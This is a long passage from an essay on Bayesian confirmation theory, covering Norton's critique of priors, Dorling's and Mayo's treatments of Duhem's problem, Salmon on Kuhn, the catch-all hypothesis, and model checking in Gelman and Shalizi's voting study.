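Norton thinks the search for a neutral prior is hopeless because probabilities cannot represent ignorance. A low probability for a claim implies a high probability for its negation, so no probability can represent having no evidence either way. Suppose someone has no idea whether an unseen ball is red, blue or green. On Norton's view, she should give the same value to "red", "blue" and "red or blue", because she has no grounds for any of them. If these values are probabilities, the third must equal the sum of the first two, which is possible only if all three are 0. By the same reasoning, "green" must also be 0, but the probabilities of the three colours have to add up to 1.

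A Bayesian can deny the premise. "Red or blue" is true whenever "red" is, and even someone who knows nothing about the ball knows that, so she has a reason to be at least as confident of "red or blue" as of "red". But a Bayesian who replies this way concedes that equal probabilities for the three colours express a definite opinion, that "red or blue" is twice as probable as "red", and Norton can fairly ask where that opinion came from.

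Other Bayesians represent ignorance by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. A person who allows every value from 0 to 1 for "red", for "blue" and for "red or blue" treats them alike, as Norton requires. But she may never learn anything. If she admits every possible Beta prior for a success rate, her set still includes means close to 0 and 1 after 600 successes in 1,000 trials. The statistician Peter Walley proposed limiting the set to priors with the weight of, say, two trials. Six successes in ten then give a range from 0.50 to 0.67, and 600 in 1,000 give a range from 0.599 to 0.601. This is an attractive account of how ignorance gives way to knowledge, but somebody still has to use judgement to set the limit at two trials.

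Learning something can also widen a set of probabilities, an effect called dilation, which Nielsen and Stewart illustrate. Suppose a person's set ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 for some claim G, and she is about to toss an unrelated fair coin. Let M be the claim that either the coin lands heads and G is true, or it lands tails and G is false. Before the toss, M has a probability of one half under every member of her set. If the coin lands heads, M is true exactly when G is, so her probability for M now ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. It has the same range if the coin lands tails. She therefore knows before the toss that her probability for M will become less precise, however the coin lands.

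Norton's alternative, the material theory of induction, does without a universal logic. He compares two inferences of the same form: some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples do; and some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples do. The first is good and the second is bad because bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" covers many different mixtures. On this view, facts about each subject justify the inductions in it, and probabilities are appropriate only where the facts support them, as in gambling or genetics.

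Bayesians can include the same facts in their background knowledge. A chemist who knows that elements are uniform will give a high probability to "all bismuth melts at the same temperature", and she can then learn that temperature from one good measurement. Norton replies that the fact about elements justifies her conclusion and the calculation only restates that fact. But he also has to explain how chemists came to know it. They learned it by induction, which on his account required other facts, and so on. He accepts this and describes scientific knowledge as a network of inductions that support one another, but a critic who asks why anyone should trust induction at all will find that no more satisfying than an unexplained prior.

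The Bayesian account has an advantage when evidence from different sources has to be combined, as Norton acknowledges. A naturalist in Europe who sees only white swans may infer that all swans are white, while one in Western Australia who sees only black swans may infer that all are black. Rules that allow each inference separately lead to a contradiction. Someone who represents all the evidence in a single probability distribution cannot reach this contradiction.

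Norton's view still fits the two researchers and their treatment fairly well. They came to agree because they both assumed that every patient had the same chance of recovery, independently of the others. If the hospital had changed its surgeons halfway through, 600 successes in 1,000 might be a poor guide to the next patient. A Bayesian can allow for this by giving some prior probability to models in which the success rate changes, and then use the theorem to calculate how much less confident to be. But she has to know something about hospitals to think of including them.

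## Reconstructions of episodes from the history of science

Some philosophers have looked in the history of science for signs that scientists reason as Bayesians recommend. They take an episode in which scientists responded to evidence, estimate what those scientists believed beforehand, and check whether conditionalisation would have produced the scientists' later beliefs. They favour episodes in which a prediction failed and scientists had to decide why.

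### Duhem's problem

A theory seldom yields predictions without auxiliary assumptions. To predict where a planet will appear tonight, an astronomer needs a law of gravitation, but also assumptions about the masses of the other planets, how the atmosphere bends light, and whether the telescope works. If the planet appears somewhere else, the law or at least one of the other assumptions is false, and logic does not determine which. In symbols, if a theory T and an auxiliary hypothesis A together entail that E will not happen, and E happens, it follows only that T and A are not both true.

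The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point early in the twentieth century. *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (Mayo 1997) quotes a passage in which he compares the physicist to a doctor. A watchmaker can take a broken watch apart and examine each wheel, but a doctor has to locate an illness from its effects on the whole body. Scientists still assign blame, though not always to the same kind of assumption. An account of evidence should explain why astronomers kept Newton's theory in the case of Uranus but gave it up in the case of Mercury.

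### Dorling's reconstruction of the Moon's acceleration

The philosopher Jon Dorling published the best-known Bayesian answer to Duhem's problem in 1979. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling 1982) explains and extends it. His example is the Moon, which astronomers had found to be very gradually speeding up. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and astronomers regarded his result as a triumph. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected calculation no longer matched the observations. Astronomers then treated the same data as a minor embarrassment. They kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that the Earth rotates steadily. If tidal friction slows the Earth, the days get longer, and the Moon appears to speed up when astronomers time it by the Earth's rotation.

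This looks like dogmatism, since the data counted heavily when they agreed with the theory and hardly at all when they didn't. Dorling tried to show that a rational person could have reacted the same way. He assigned a prior of 0.9 to Newton's theory and 0.6 to the auxiliary hypothesis that tidal friction and similar influences were too small to matter, and he treated the two as independent. He put the probability of an acceleration of the observed size and direction at 1/20 if friction did matter, whether or not Newton's theory was true.

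Dorling also needed the probability of the anomaly if Newton was wrong and friction was negligible. Most rival theories had the same difficulty as Newton's, because their equations work equally well with time running backwards and so cannot produce a steady long-term acceleration. Theories in which gravity takes time to travel could produce one, but Laplace had shown for one attractive class of them that it would be far too large unless gravity travelled enormously faster than light. Dorling guessed that a typical astronomer would give about 2 per cent of the probability reserved for Newton's rivals, known and unknown, to theories that could account for the anomaly. The probability of the anomaly under the rivals is therefore 1/1,000, one-fiftieth of its probability with friction.

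| | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton right, friction negligible | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Newton right, friction matters | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| Newton wrong, friction negligible | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| Newton wrong, friction matters | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

Newton's theory falls from 0.9 to 0.897. The hypothesis that friction is negligible falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

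In his later paper Dorling worked out which of these numbers matter. If r is the ratio of 1/50, the table reduces to two formulas:

posterior odds of T = prior odds of T / (1 + r × prior odds of A)

posterior odds of A = r × P(not-T) × prior odds of A

The figure of 1/20 no longer appears in the calculation. Dorling had originally thought that the precision of astronomical measurements helped to explain the lopsided result, but it makes no difference to a refutation. It would have mattered to a confirmation, because if Laplace's calculation had been right, a match with only a 1 in 20 chance of happening by accident would have been strong evidence for Newton.

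The result holds even when the theory starts out less probable than the auxiliary, which he had also not expected. Priors of 0.9 for the theory and 0.99 for the auxiliary become 0.75 and 0.165, and priors of 0.6 and 0.9 become 0.56 and 0.067. Dorling thinks some astronomers may have started from priors like the second pair. He calls the conclusion robust because the auxiliary's probability falls much more than the theory's throughout the range of priors he considers plausible.

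The same formulas with r = 1 describe a situation in which the rivals explain the anomaly as well as friction does.

| Priors (theory, auxiliary) | Posteriors if r = 1/50 | Posteriors if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 | 0.897, 0.003 | 0.78, 0.13 |
| 0.9, 0.99 | 0.75, 0.165 | 0.08, 0.91 |
| 0.6, 0.9 | 0.56, 0.067 | 0.13, 0.78 |

When the rivals do well, most of the blame falls on the hypothesis that was less probable at the start, as one would expect. When they do badly, most of it falls on the auxiliary, even if the auxiliary started out far more probable than the theory. With Dorling's original priors, the auxiliary gets more of the blame in both columns, so his variants illustrate the importance of rivals better than his original example does.

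Dorling uses this to explain why protecting a theory can be reasonable in astronomy and unreasonable elsewhere. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism, but they rose. A Marxist can blame an auxiliary assumption, such as one about how much power workers have. But most rival theories led people to expect rising living standards, and Marx must have been nearly certain of the auxiliary, since his prediction of revolution depended on it. This case is close to the middle row with r = 1, where the theory's probability drops from 0.9 to 0.08.

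The auxiliary's fall to 0.003 is less secure than the theory's survival. Dorling takes Adams's mathematics as correct, although Laplace had just turned out to be wrong on the same problem. If an astronomer thought there was one chance in ten that Adams had made a mistake, and that a mistake would account for the discrepancy as readily as friction would, the results would change. The theory would still have a final probability of about 0.91, but the hypothesis that friction is negligible would have one of about 0.12, 40 times Dorling's figure.

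### Mayo's objection and her alternative

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, compares Dorling's calculation to a homework exercise in which the student is told that astronomers blamed friction and has to find probabilities that lead to that answer. If all the probabilities for the theory and the auxiliary are swapped, the same anomaly lowers the theory's probability to 0.003 and leaves the auxiliary's at 0.897. Bayes' theorem permits either verdict, so Mayo concludes that it cannot determine which one is warranted.

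The result depends on which numbers are swapped. Swapping only the priors gives the bottom row of the table, where the theory's probability is 0.56. Swapping only the likelihoods, with priors of 0.9 and 0.6, lowers it to 0.07. But swapping the likelihoods means supposing that the rivals to Newton's theory could easily produce the acceleration and that friction could not. Laplace's calculation about the speed of gravity, which anyone can check, counts against that. So the exercise is less arbitrary than Mayo suggests, at least for the rivals people knew about.

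Her objection about rivals nobody had thought of is stronger. She objects that Dorling leaves a probability of only 0.1 for all alternatives to Newton's theory combined, and cites the philosopher Abner Shimony's advice to reserve a good deal of probability for the catch-all hypothesis. If we follow that advice and start Newton's theory at 0.5, its probability falls only to 0.49, and that of the auxiliary still falls to 0.015. The result is more sensitive to how probable the unknown theories would make the anomaly, which no astronomer could have calculated.

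She mainly objects that the auxiliary's probability falls to 0.003 although nobody in the reconstruction has measured tidal friction. She distinguishes positive evidence that an auxiliary is false from a lack of good evidence that it is true. Astronomers who had only modest evidence that friction was negligible were right not to reject Newton's theory, but in her view they were not yet entitled to be almost certain that friction was the cause.

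Mayo therefore asks which hypotheses have passed severe tests. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the result fits it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. Suppose researchers compare people exposed to a chemical with people who were not, and find an excess of lung cancer so large that it would occur only 1 per cent of the time if the chemical were harmless. The claim that the chemical is dangerous has passed a severe test. Now suppose they find no excess of lung cancer, but search through other illnesses until one shows an equally striking excess. The claim that the chemical causes that illness has not passed a severe test, because with twenty independent illnesses to search, the chance of at least one such false alarm is about 18 per cent. Searching in this way makes it too easy to find a danger, and Mayo thinks Dorling's procedure makes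 it too easy to blame an auxiliary.

On her account, scientists solve Duhem's problem by testing auxiliaries separately. A doctor can test for a throat infection without listing every possible cause of a fever or estimating how probable each one is. Physicists can likewise create conditions in which a suspected disturbance ought to appear, and rule it out if it doesn't, whatever they think of the main theory.

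Dorling and Mayo both discuss the solar eclipse of 1919, when British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun to measure how far its gravity bends light. At Sobral in Brazil, one telescope gave the deflection that Einstein had predicted, while a larger one supported Newton. According to Dorling, the astronomers sided with Einstein because heat could have distorted the larger telescope's mirror and shifted its images towards Newton's prediction, while nobody could think of a fault that would have shifted the smaller telescope's images towards Einstein's. The two results together were therefore much more probable if Einstein was right. Mayo says Arthur Eddington and others showed by a detailed analysis of the data that the mirror was to blame, and that "nobody cared how strongly Eddington believed in Einstein". Dorling thinks there was no direct evidence of distortion until someone re-examined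 the photographs years later, a disagreement about historical fact that neither reconstruction can settle.

Defenders of Newton suggested that something other than gravity had bent the light. Mayo objects that a committed Newtonian, such as the physicist Oliver Lodge, could choose degrees of belief that made this suggestion respectable. Dorling's formulas support her objection. Suppose Lodge assigned a probability of 0.9 to Newton's theory and 0.6 to the hypothesis that nothing else was bending the light, and thought the observed deflection as likely under some other influence as under Einstein's theory. After the observation, his probability for Newton's theory would fall only to 0.78, while his probability for another influence would rise from 0.4 to 0.87 without any independent evidence for it.

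But Mayo also says that much of the work in such disputes is finding out whether a proposed cause could really produce the effect. If physicists convinced Lodge that the other influence was 50 times less likely than Einstein's theory to produce the observed deflection, his probability for Newton's theory would fall to about 0.11. A Bayesian can therefore get likelihoods from the tests Mayo describes. Mayo can fairly reply that the scientists did the important work by carrying out the tests.

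Howson replied in 1997, and Mayo (1997), in *Response to Howson and Laudan*, reports and answers his argument. Howson says that everyone wants to know how probable a hypothesis is after a test, and that it is "simply fallacious" to judge a hypothesis by a test's error rates instead. In his example, 999 people in 1,000 have a disease. Everyone without it tests negative, but so do 5 per cent of those who have it. A negative result fits the hypothesis that a person is healthy, and would be rare if the person were ill. Yet about 50 ill people test negative for every healthy person who does, so someone who tests negative is 98 per cent likely to have the disease.

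Mayo replaces the disease with unreadiness for college. Mary passes an entrance test that every student who is ready passes, along with 5 per cent of those who are not. If she comes from a district where 999 students in 1,000 are unready, Howson's method counts her as unready even though she passed. If she comes from a suburb where half the students are ready, the method gives her a 95 per cent probability of being ready on the same score. Mayo thinks the evidence from Mary's score should not depend on how many of her neighbours are ready. Mayo adds that the test is too crude for a pass to be good evidence that Mary is ready, but that a pass certainly isn't evidence that she is unready.

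Howson is right about what to believe of someone picked at random, for the same reason that doctors must consider how common breast cancer is. But Newton's theory did not come from a population of theories of which 90 per cent are known to be true, so Howson's example does not support Dorling's prior. Gregory Wheeler, in *Error Statistics and Duhem's Problem*, thinks that nobody, including Mayo, has a well-developed solution to Duhem's problem.

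In a passage from the same issue of the journal, which Mayo later quoted on her blog, Howson also conceded that "nothing valuable is lost by abandoning updating rules". This affects Dorling's argument, because Dorling regards conditionalisation as strictly compulsory and relies on it to argue that the astronomers' reaction was the rational one. If Howson is right, an astronomer who responded to Adams by giving up Newton's theory would have broken no Bayesian rule, provided the new beliefs were coherent. Dorling's numbers would then show that keeping the theory was permissible, but not that rationality required it.

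### Glymour's charge

Glymour had complained more generally in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (1980) that one can almost always make a particular inference agree with the Bayesian scheme by choosing suitable degrees of belief, "but we learn nothing from this agreement". He also thinks such reconstructions describe the wrong thing, because scientists argue to persuade anyone who accepts their premises, not to report their own state of mind. Correctly identifying Newton's degrees of belief would not explain why his arguments should have influenced anyone else.

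But Dorling did learn something from his reconstruction. In 1979 he believed that the result depended on precise measurements and on a theory that started out well ahead of its auxiliary. He later found from his own algebra that he was wrong on both counts. The importance of rival theories followed from his assumptions, but he had not seen this when he made them, and it is not obvious without the calculation. In Mayo's informal account, we should blame an auxiliary when there is a lot of evidence for the theory, little for the auxiliary, and no other plausible explanation of the anomaly. Dorling's variants suggest that the last condition can be enough by itself. This part of the reconstruction also answers Glymour's point about persuasion, because "no other theory explains this either" is an argument that one astronomer can put to another, unlike "I give Newton 0.9".

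Dorling found another surprising result in two experiments on quantum theory. Both tested it against local hidden-variable theories, in which particles carry unobserved properties that fix their behaviour and no influence travels faster than light. Richard Holt's experiment went against quantum theory, and John Clauser's supported it. Dorling supposes that both men slightly favoured hidden variables, giving quantum theory a probability of 0.45, and that they were 80 per cent confident in Holt's apparatus but only 50 per cent confident in Clauser's. Holt's result lowers the probability of quantum theory to 0.14. Clauser's first results, which still have a 1 per cent chance of being a fluke, then raise it to 0.89, and confidence in Holt's apparatus drops below 10 per cent.

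So a tentative result from the less trusted apparatus outweighs a firmer one from the more trusted apparatus, against the experimenters' own preferences. This is because quantum theory predicts correlations that an insensitive apparatus could easily miss but could hardly create. Dorling admits that he chose his assumptions to make the case as paradoxical as possible, though he suspects they are not far from the truth. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a failure to find an effect can be weaker evidence than a modest success in finding it.

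Another of Dorling's cases supports Glymour. The Einstein–de Haas experiment tested the idea that tiny circulating electric currents cause magnetism, and its result differed from the prediction by a factor of two. Physicists still counted it as strong evidence for the theory. To explain this, Dorling puts the odds against some unknown disturbance at 1,000 to 1 or more, and the probability of the result without circulating currents at considerably less than 1 in 1,000. If that second probability is 1 in 10,000, the result multiplies the theory's odds by about 10, but if it is 1 in 100, the result divides them by about 10. Nobody measured this probability, and the only apparent reason to prefer the smaller figure is that it leads to the physicists' conclusion.

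Dorling's method can therefore make a failed prediction harmless, damaging or favourable, depending on the numbers chosen. Glymour is right that finding numbers to fit one historical verdict teaches little. One can learn more by varying the numbers to see which ones the verdict depends on, as Dorling did for the Moon.

### Prout's hypothesis

In their 1989 book, Howson and Urbach applied Dorling's approach to chemistry. In the early nineteenth century William Prout, an English doctor, proposed that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Careful measurements of chlorine, however, gave about 35.5 times hydrogen's weight. *Elements and Atoms*, Le Moyne College's online history of chemistry, says that the hypothesis led to increasingly accurate measurements, and that some researchers modified it in response to contrary results. Others suspected the measurements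 or the purity of the samples. According to Mayo, Howson and Urbach chose probabilities very close to Dorling's and got a similar though less striking result, in which the evidence lowered the probability of the auxiliary assumptions more than that of Prout's hypothesis.

Prout's own data could not justify a high prior for his hypothesis. An exercise in Le Moyne College's *Prout's hypothesis* shows that the uncertainty in his figure for the density of chlorine was about half the density of hydrogen. With an error that large, almost any true value is compatible with a whole number, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Later chemists had better reasons for a high prior, because many of the atomic weights they measured lay close to whole numbers. To justify it, a Bayesian would have to show that this pattern was too regular to be an accident.

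Chemists eventually discovered that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37. The measurements were accurate and Prout was not far wrong. Chemists had mistakenly assumed that all the atoms of an element weigh the same, which hardly anyone had thought to question. A calculation that divides the blame between Prout's hypothesis and faulty measurements omits the possibility that this assumption is false, unless a catch-all hypothesis covers it.

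Howson and Urbach concluded from such cases that the Bayesian model is "essentially correct", and that theories without probabilities seem to have no means of dealing with Duhem's problem. Mayo answers that her account describes the same decisions without giving any hypothesis a probability. If two accounts of evidence both fit an episode, the fit cannot show which is correct. John Earman, a philosopher sympathetic to Bayesianism, took a position in between. Mayo quotes him as calling Dorling's analysis a "highly qualified success", because it represents Duhem's problem in an illuminating way without solving it. This seems fair, since Dorling's formulas identify the questions that need answers, such as how well the rivals explain the anomaly, but scientists have to answer them by other means.

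### Salmon's Bayesian reading of Kuhn

The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that proof alone cannot settle a choice between fundamental theories. He later listed five standards that scientists share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scientists may interpret each standard differently, and the standards can conflict, as when one theory is more accurate but its rival applies to a wider range of phenomena. Critics accused Kuhn of making science irrational. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, replies that much of what Kuhn described fits into Bayes' theorem.

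Salmon treats simplicity and consistency with accepted theories as reasons for a higher prior. Fruitfulness matters in several ways. For example, a fruitful theory predicts things nobody expected, and such predictions count heavily when they come true. By contrast, Salmon thinks scientists value scope and accuracy mainly because they want more information, or because an approximate theory is easier to use, and he gives scope no role in his Bayesian account. His account covers only part of Kuhn's list, which fits the view of Popper and Deutsch that scientists want more from a theory than a high probability.

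Like Mayo, Salmon doubts that anyone can estimate the likelihood of evidence on the catch-all hypothesis, since that would mean guessing the future history of science. He avoids the problem by comparing two theories at a time. The ratio of their posteriors is the ratio of their priors multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the catch-all drops out. His own example from optics shows the drawback of leaving it out. In 1831 the Scottish physicist David Brewster pointed out that some gases block light of one precise colour but let through colours that are almost identical. He could not see how the wave theory would explain this, but the particle theory he preferred could not explain it either, so the comparison favours neither. Physicists later explained the effect with a theory of the atom that nobody had imagined in 1831, and Salmon remarks that, in hindsight, the catch-all looked very strong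 at that point.

Salmon deals with auxiliary hypotheses by adding them to the theory. If the Earth goes round the Sun, as Copernicus claimed, the stars should appear to shift over a year, but even Tycho Brahe, the best observer of the sixteenth century, could detect no shift. Copernicans could answer that the stars are enormously far away. Adding this claim to the theory makes the missing shift probable but lowers the theory's prior, because most people then found such distances incredible. Salmon thinks Tycho's compromise, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth, was clearly the best theory available until Newton.

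Kuhn had already considered the suggestion that scientists follow a Bayesian procedure. He replied that each scientist must complete the calculation with personal judgements, so in effect they all use different procedures. Salmon, a leading defender of the Bayesian view, prefers to say that they use the same procedure with different inputs, which amounts to much the same thing. He does try to restrict the inputs. A scientist's prior should estimate how often similar hypotheses have succeeded, and should not depend on whether the scientist has a hangover or dislikes the person who proposed the hypothesis. But he admits that scientists cannot fully spell out the experience behind such estimates. He concludes, in agreement with critics of the Bayesian view, that "the algorithms are trivial" and that what matters is the scientific judgement that supplies the probabilities.

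### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Dorling wrote partly in response to commentators who had read Kuhn and others and concluded that scientists are dogmatic. A reconstruction is well suited to answering that charge. The claim that no reasonable person could have kept Newton's theory after Adams's correction is false if even one plausible set of coherent beliefs would have led a person to keep it, and Dorling provides several. It is much harder to show that the astronomers held such beliefs, or that their beliefs changed because they weighed the evidence in this way.

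Dorling knew the danger of choosing numbers to fit. He says that one should insert one's best guesses about what scientists believed, without regard to how the calculation will turn out, and then check that the result survives reasonable changes. But he already knew what the astronomers had decided, and that tides really do slow the Earth. Most of his main examples also end with scientists backing a theory that did well later. But Dorling also defends the physicist Robert Dicke's use of Mercury's orbit as evidence for a theory that later failed, and Salmon sides with Tycho against Copernicus. These cases carry more weight because Dorling and Salmon could not have reached their verdicts simply by asking who turned out to be right.

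Historians could reduce the problem by selecting episodes before knowing whether they suit the Bayesian account, and by having one group estimate the probabilities from letters and papers while another does the calculations. They would still have little evidence to use. Glymour notes that Copernicus, Kepler, Newton, Maxwell and Einstein gave no probabilistic arguments for their theories. He knows of a few exceptions, including Laplace and a seventeenth-century astronomer, studied by Dorling, who used probability to compare the systems of Ptolemy and Copernicus and favoured Ptolemy's.

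## What statisticians do when every model on the list is wrong

When chemists disputed chlorine's atomic weight, nobody had listed the correct explanation as a possibility. Conditionalisation could not have supplied it, because a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

Statisticians face this problem all the time. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2011) observe that everyone in social science agrees that all the models in use are false, and that an analyst with enough data could reject any of them. Many analysts use Bayes' theorem to fit these models, so the other steps they take help to show how much of their reasoning the theorem covers.

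### The catch-all and theories nobody had conceived

A Bayesian who reserves some probability for the catch-all hypothesis also needs the probability of the evidence if none of the listed theories is true. This is the average of the evidence's probability under every unlisted theory, weighted by each theory's probability, and she can't calculate it without knowing what those theories are.

A Bayesian's guess at how probable the evidence is under unknown theories can decide the result. Suppose theories A and B each have a prior of 0.45, the catch-all has a prior of 0.1, and the evidence has a probability of 0.02 under A and 0.001 under B. If she guesses 0.0001 for the catch-all, her posterior for A is 0.95. If she guesses 0.5, it is 0.15. She doesn't need the guess if she uses Salmon's method of comparing two theories at a time, because A is 20 times as probable as B in both cases, but she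 can't use that comparison to decide whether to believe A.

David Chapman, a former artificial-intelligence researcher, gives a comic example in *The probability of green cheese*, an essay on his website Meaningness. An astronomer's instrument identifies minerals on the Moon by comparing their light with a database, and one night it reports green cheese with a probability of 0.9837. She doesn't believe it and wonders whether a cleaner dropped a crumb on the lens. Then she remembers that it is April Fools' Day, and later that the Chinese space agency has promised Western scientists a "special surprise". Each idea changes her opinion, but the software's model included none of them. Chapman concludes that the catch-all hypothesis is a model of the rest of the universe. A Bayesian can reply that the astronomer weighs these explanations as the theorem recommends, starting from a tiny prior for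 lunar cheese. That seems right, but she had to think of the explanations before she could weigh them.

When somebody invents a new theory, a Bayesian has to assign it a probability. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities unchanged. A would still be 20 times as probable as B, but the rule does not determine how probable the new theory should be. Gelman and Shalizi find a different assumption in Salmon's Bayesian reading of Kuhn, that the new theory had a positive prior all along. They call this "a truly remarkable form of Platonism", because scientists would have needed a prior for the theory before anyone had stated it.

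The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that theories nobody has conceived are a serious threat to present ones. Scientists often support a fundamental theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the truth is among the theories they considered. Stanford finds that they have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that later scientists accepted and that the evidence of the time supported equally well. His main cases are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds particles, which collect in the reproductive organs. According to Stanford, Darwin never conceived of the idea that parents and children are alike because both develop from the same inherited material.

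Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably in the same position about fundamental matters. Critics can answer that far more people now search for alternatives, and that some lists look complete, since hardly anyone expects a rival to the claim that blood circulates. A Bayesian can use the historical record to justify giving the catch-all a high prior in fundamental physics and a low one in anatomy. This is sensible, but it doesn't help determine the catch-all's likelihood.

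### How a posterior settles on a false model

Statisticians call a model misspecified if none of its parameter settings matches the process that produced the data. The convergence theorems don't cover this case, because they require the truth to have some prior probability. Instead, the posterior usually gathers on the setting closest to the truth in relative entropy, which measures how much worse a model predicts the data than the true process would. If an outcome has a true probability of q and a model gives it p, the relative entropy is

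q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is zero when p equals q. Gelman and Shalizi give the general result that after n observations the posterior of each setting is roughly proportional to

prior × e^(−n(d − d*))

where d is the setting's relative entropy and d* is the lowest on the list. Every setting that falls short of the best one loses probability exponentially, however high its prior.

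The closest model in this sense can give the wrong answer to a scientific question. Suppose a treatment works for 70 per cent of patients, but a researcher considers only two hypotheses, that it works for 40 per cent and that it works for 95 per cent. The 95 per cent figure is nearer the truth, but its relative entropy is 0.32, compared with 0.18 for the 40 per cent figure. If the treatment worked for 95 per cent, only 1 patient in 20 would fail to recover, so 30 failures in 100 count heavily against that hypothesis. After 70 successes and 30 failures, the likelihood ratio favours 40 per cent by about 1.2 million to 1. The researcher will be nearly certain, wrongly, that the treatment doesn't help more than half of patients, and more data will make her more certain.

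The posterior may also never settle. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 25 per cent of the time or that it lands heads 75 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the 75 per cent hypothesis by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After 10,000 tosses, heads or tails will typically be ahead by about 100, which gives odds of 3^100 to 1, or about 5 × 10^47 to 1, in favour of one false hypothesis over the other. As the tosses continue, the lead will keep switching between heads and tails, so the posterior will keep moving from near-certainty in one hypothesis to near-certainty in the other.

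Few researchers would consider only two success rates, but a model that allows every rate from 0 to 1 can be misspecified too. Suppose the hospital did change its surgeons halfway through the trial of 1,000 patients, and that 350 of the first 500 recovered but only 250 of the next 500. The pessimist and the optimist would still agree on a success rate of about 0.6, although no patient had that chance of recovery. This figure summarises the whole trial fairly but poorly predicts the outcome for the new surgeon's next patient. The posterior does not reveal this problem, because it compares the possible rates only with one another. Kruschke (2013) writes in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian* that the posterior indicates only which of the available values are "less bad than the others".

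### Checking a model against simulated data

Statisticians look for errors in a model by asking whether the fitted model could plausibly have produced the data. Gelman, Meng and Stern wrote in 1996 that any meaningful Bayesian analysis should include such a check. According to *The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021), the most common method is the posterior predictive check, which goes back to papers by Guttman in 1967 and Rubin in 1984.

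In the hospital example, the analyst first fits the model with a constant success rate and obtains a posterior for that rate. She draws a rate at random from the posterior, uses it to simulate the results of 1,000 patients, and repeats this several thousand times. She then chooses a test statistic, which is a feature of the data such as the number of recoveries in the first half of the trial minus the number in the second half. This difference is between −31 and 31 in about 95 per cent of the simulated trials, but it was 100 in the real trial. The posterior predictive p-value is the probability that a simulated trial would have a larger difference than the real one, and here it is less than one in a billion. She concludes that the model fails, probably because it assumes that the success rate stayed constant throughout the trial.

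The choice of statistic matters. If she had used the total number of recoveries, the simulated totals would have clustered around 600, because she had fitted the rate to that total. The p-value would have been close to one half, and she would have noticed nothing wrong.

Using the same data to fit a model and to check it pulls p-values towards 0.5, so a correct model may produce a p-value below 0.05 much less than 5 per cent of the time. When the epidemiologist Sander Greenland raised the question of calibration, Gelman (2014) replied in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* that the p-value is simply the probability, according to the fitted model, of data more extreme than those observed. He prefers to compare the real and simulated data on graphs, and asks whether the purpose is to reject models at a stated rate or to explore how they fail. His answer is reasonable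 for someone who intends to improve the model, but not for a regulator who needs to know how often a procedure will miss a bad one.

A check of this kind does not require a rival model. Gelman and Shalizi think science works this way too. By 1900, Mercury's orbit, the photoelectric effect and several other anomalies had shown that something in Newtonian physics would have to change, although nobody yet had relativity or quantum mechanics. On the usual Bayesian account, refuting a theory means finding an alternative with a much higher likelihood. A Bayesian could say that the physicists of 1900 were moving probability to the catch-all, but that again requires the catch-all's likelihood, which nobody can calculate.

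### Gelman and Shalizi's voting study

Gelman and Shalizi use such checks to argue that philosophers have misdescribed Bayesian statistics. In what they call "the usual story", a scientist gives each model a prior probability and updates it as evidence accumulates, until one model is clearly the most probable. They say that good Bayesian statisticians work more like Popper's scientists, who deduce the consequences of a bold hypothesis and look for the ones that fail.

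Their main example comes from Gelman's research on how income affects voting in the United States. He and his colleagues began with a model in which the probability that a person votes Republican is

Pr(Republican) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

Here x is the person's income category, from −2 for the poorest to 2 for the richest. The number a differs from state to state, so Utah can be more Republican than California, but the slope b is the same everywhere. If a is 0 and b is 0.3, for instance, the probability rises from 35 per cent among the poorest voters to 65 per cent among the richest.

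The researchers plotted each state's survey results next to the fitted curves and saw that the curves did not match the data. They therefore let b vary by state as well. The new model showed that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich states such as Connecticut, which was a substantial discovery about American politics. After the 2008 election they added ethnic groups, and the improved model failed too. They replaced it with one in which support could rise and fall irregularly with income.

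They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true. They used Bayes' theorem to estimate the numbers within each model. This helped because the surveys included few people from small states, and the model could combine each state's data with the pattern in the others. The theorem let them fit a model rich enough to be worth testing, but they learned from a graph that the slopes varied.

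Gelman and King's study of redrawn electoral districts followed the same course. They first assumed that redrawing a state's districts shifted the advantage towards one party by a constant amount. They saw from a graph that this was wrong, and with a new model they found that redrawing mainly reduced the advantage of whichever party had one.

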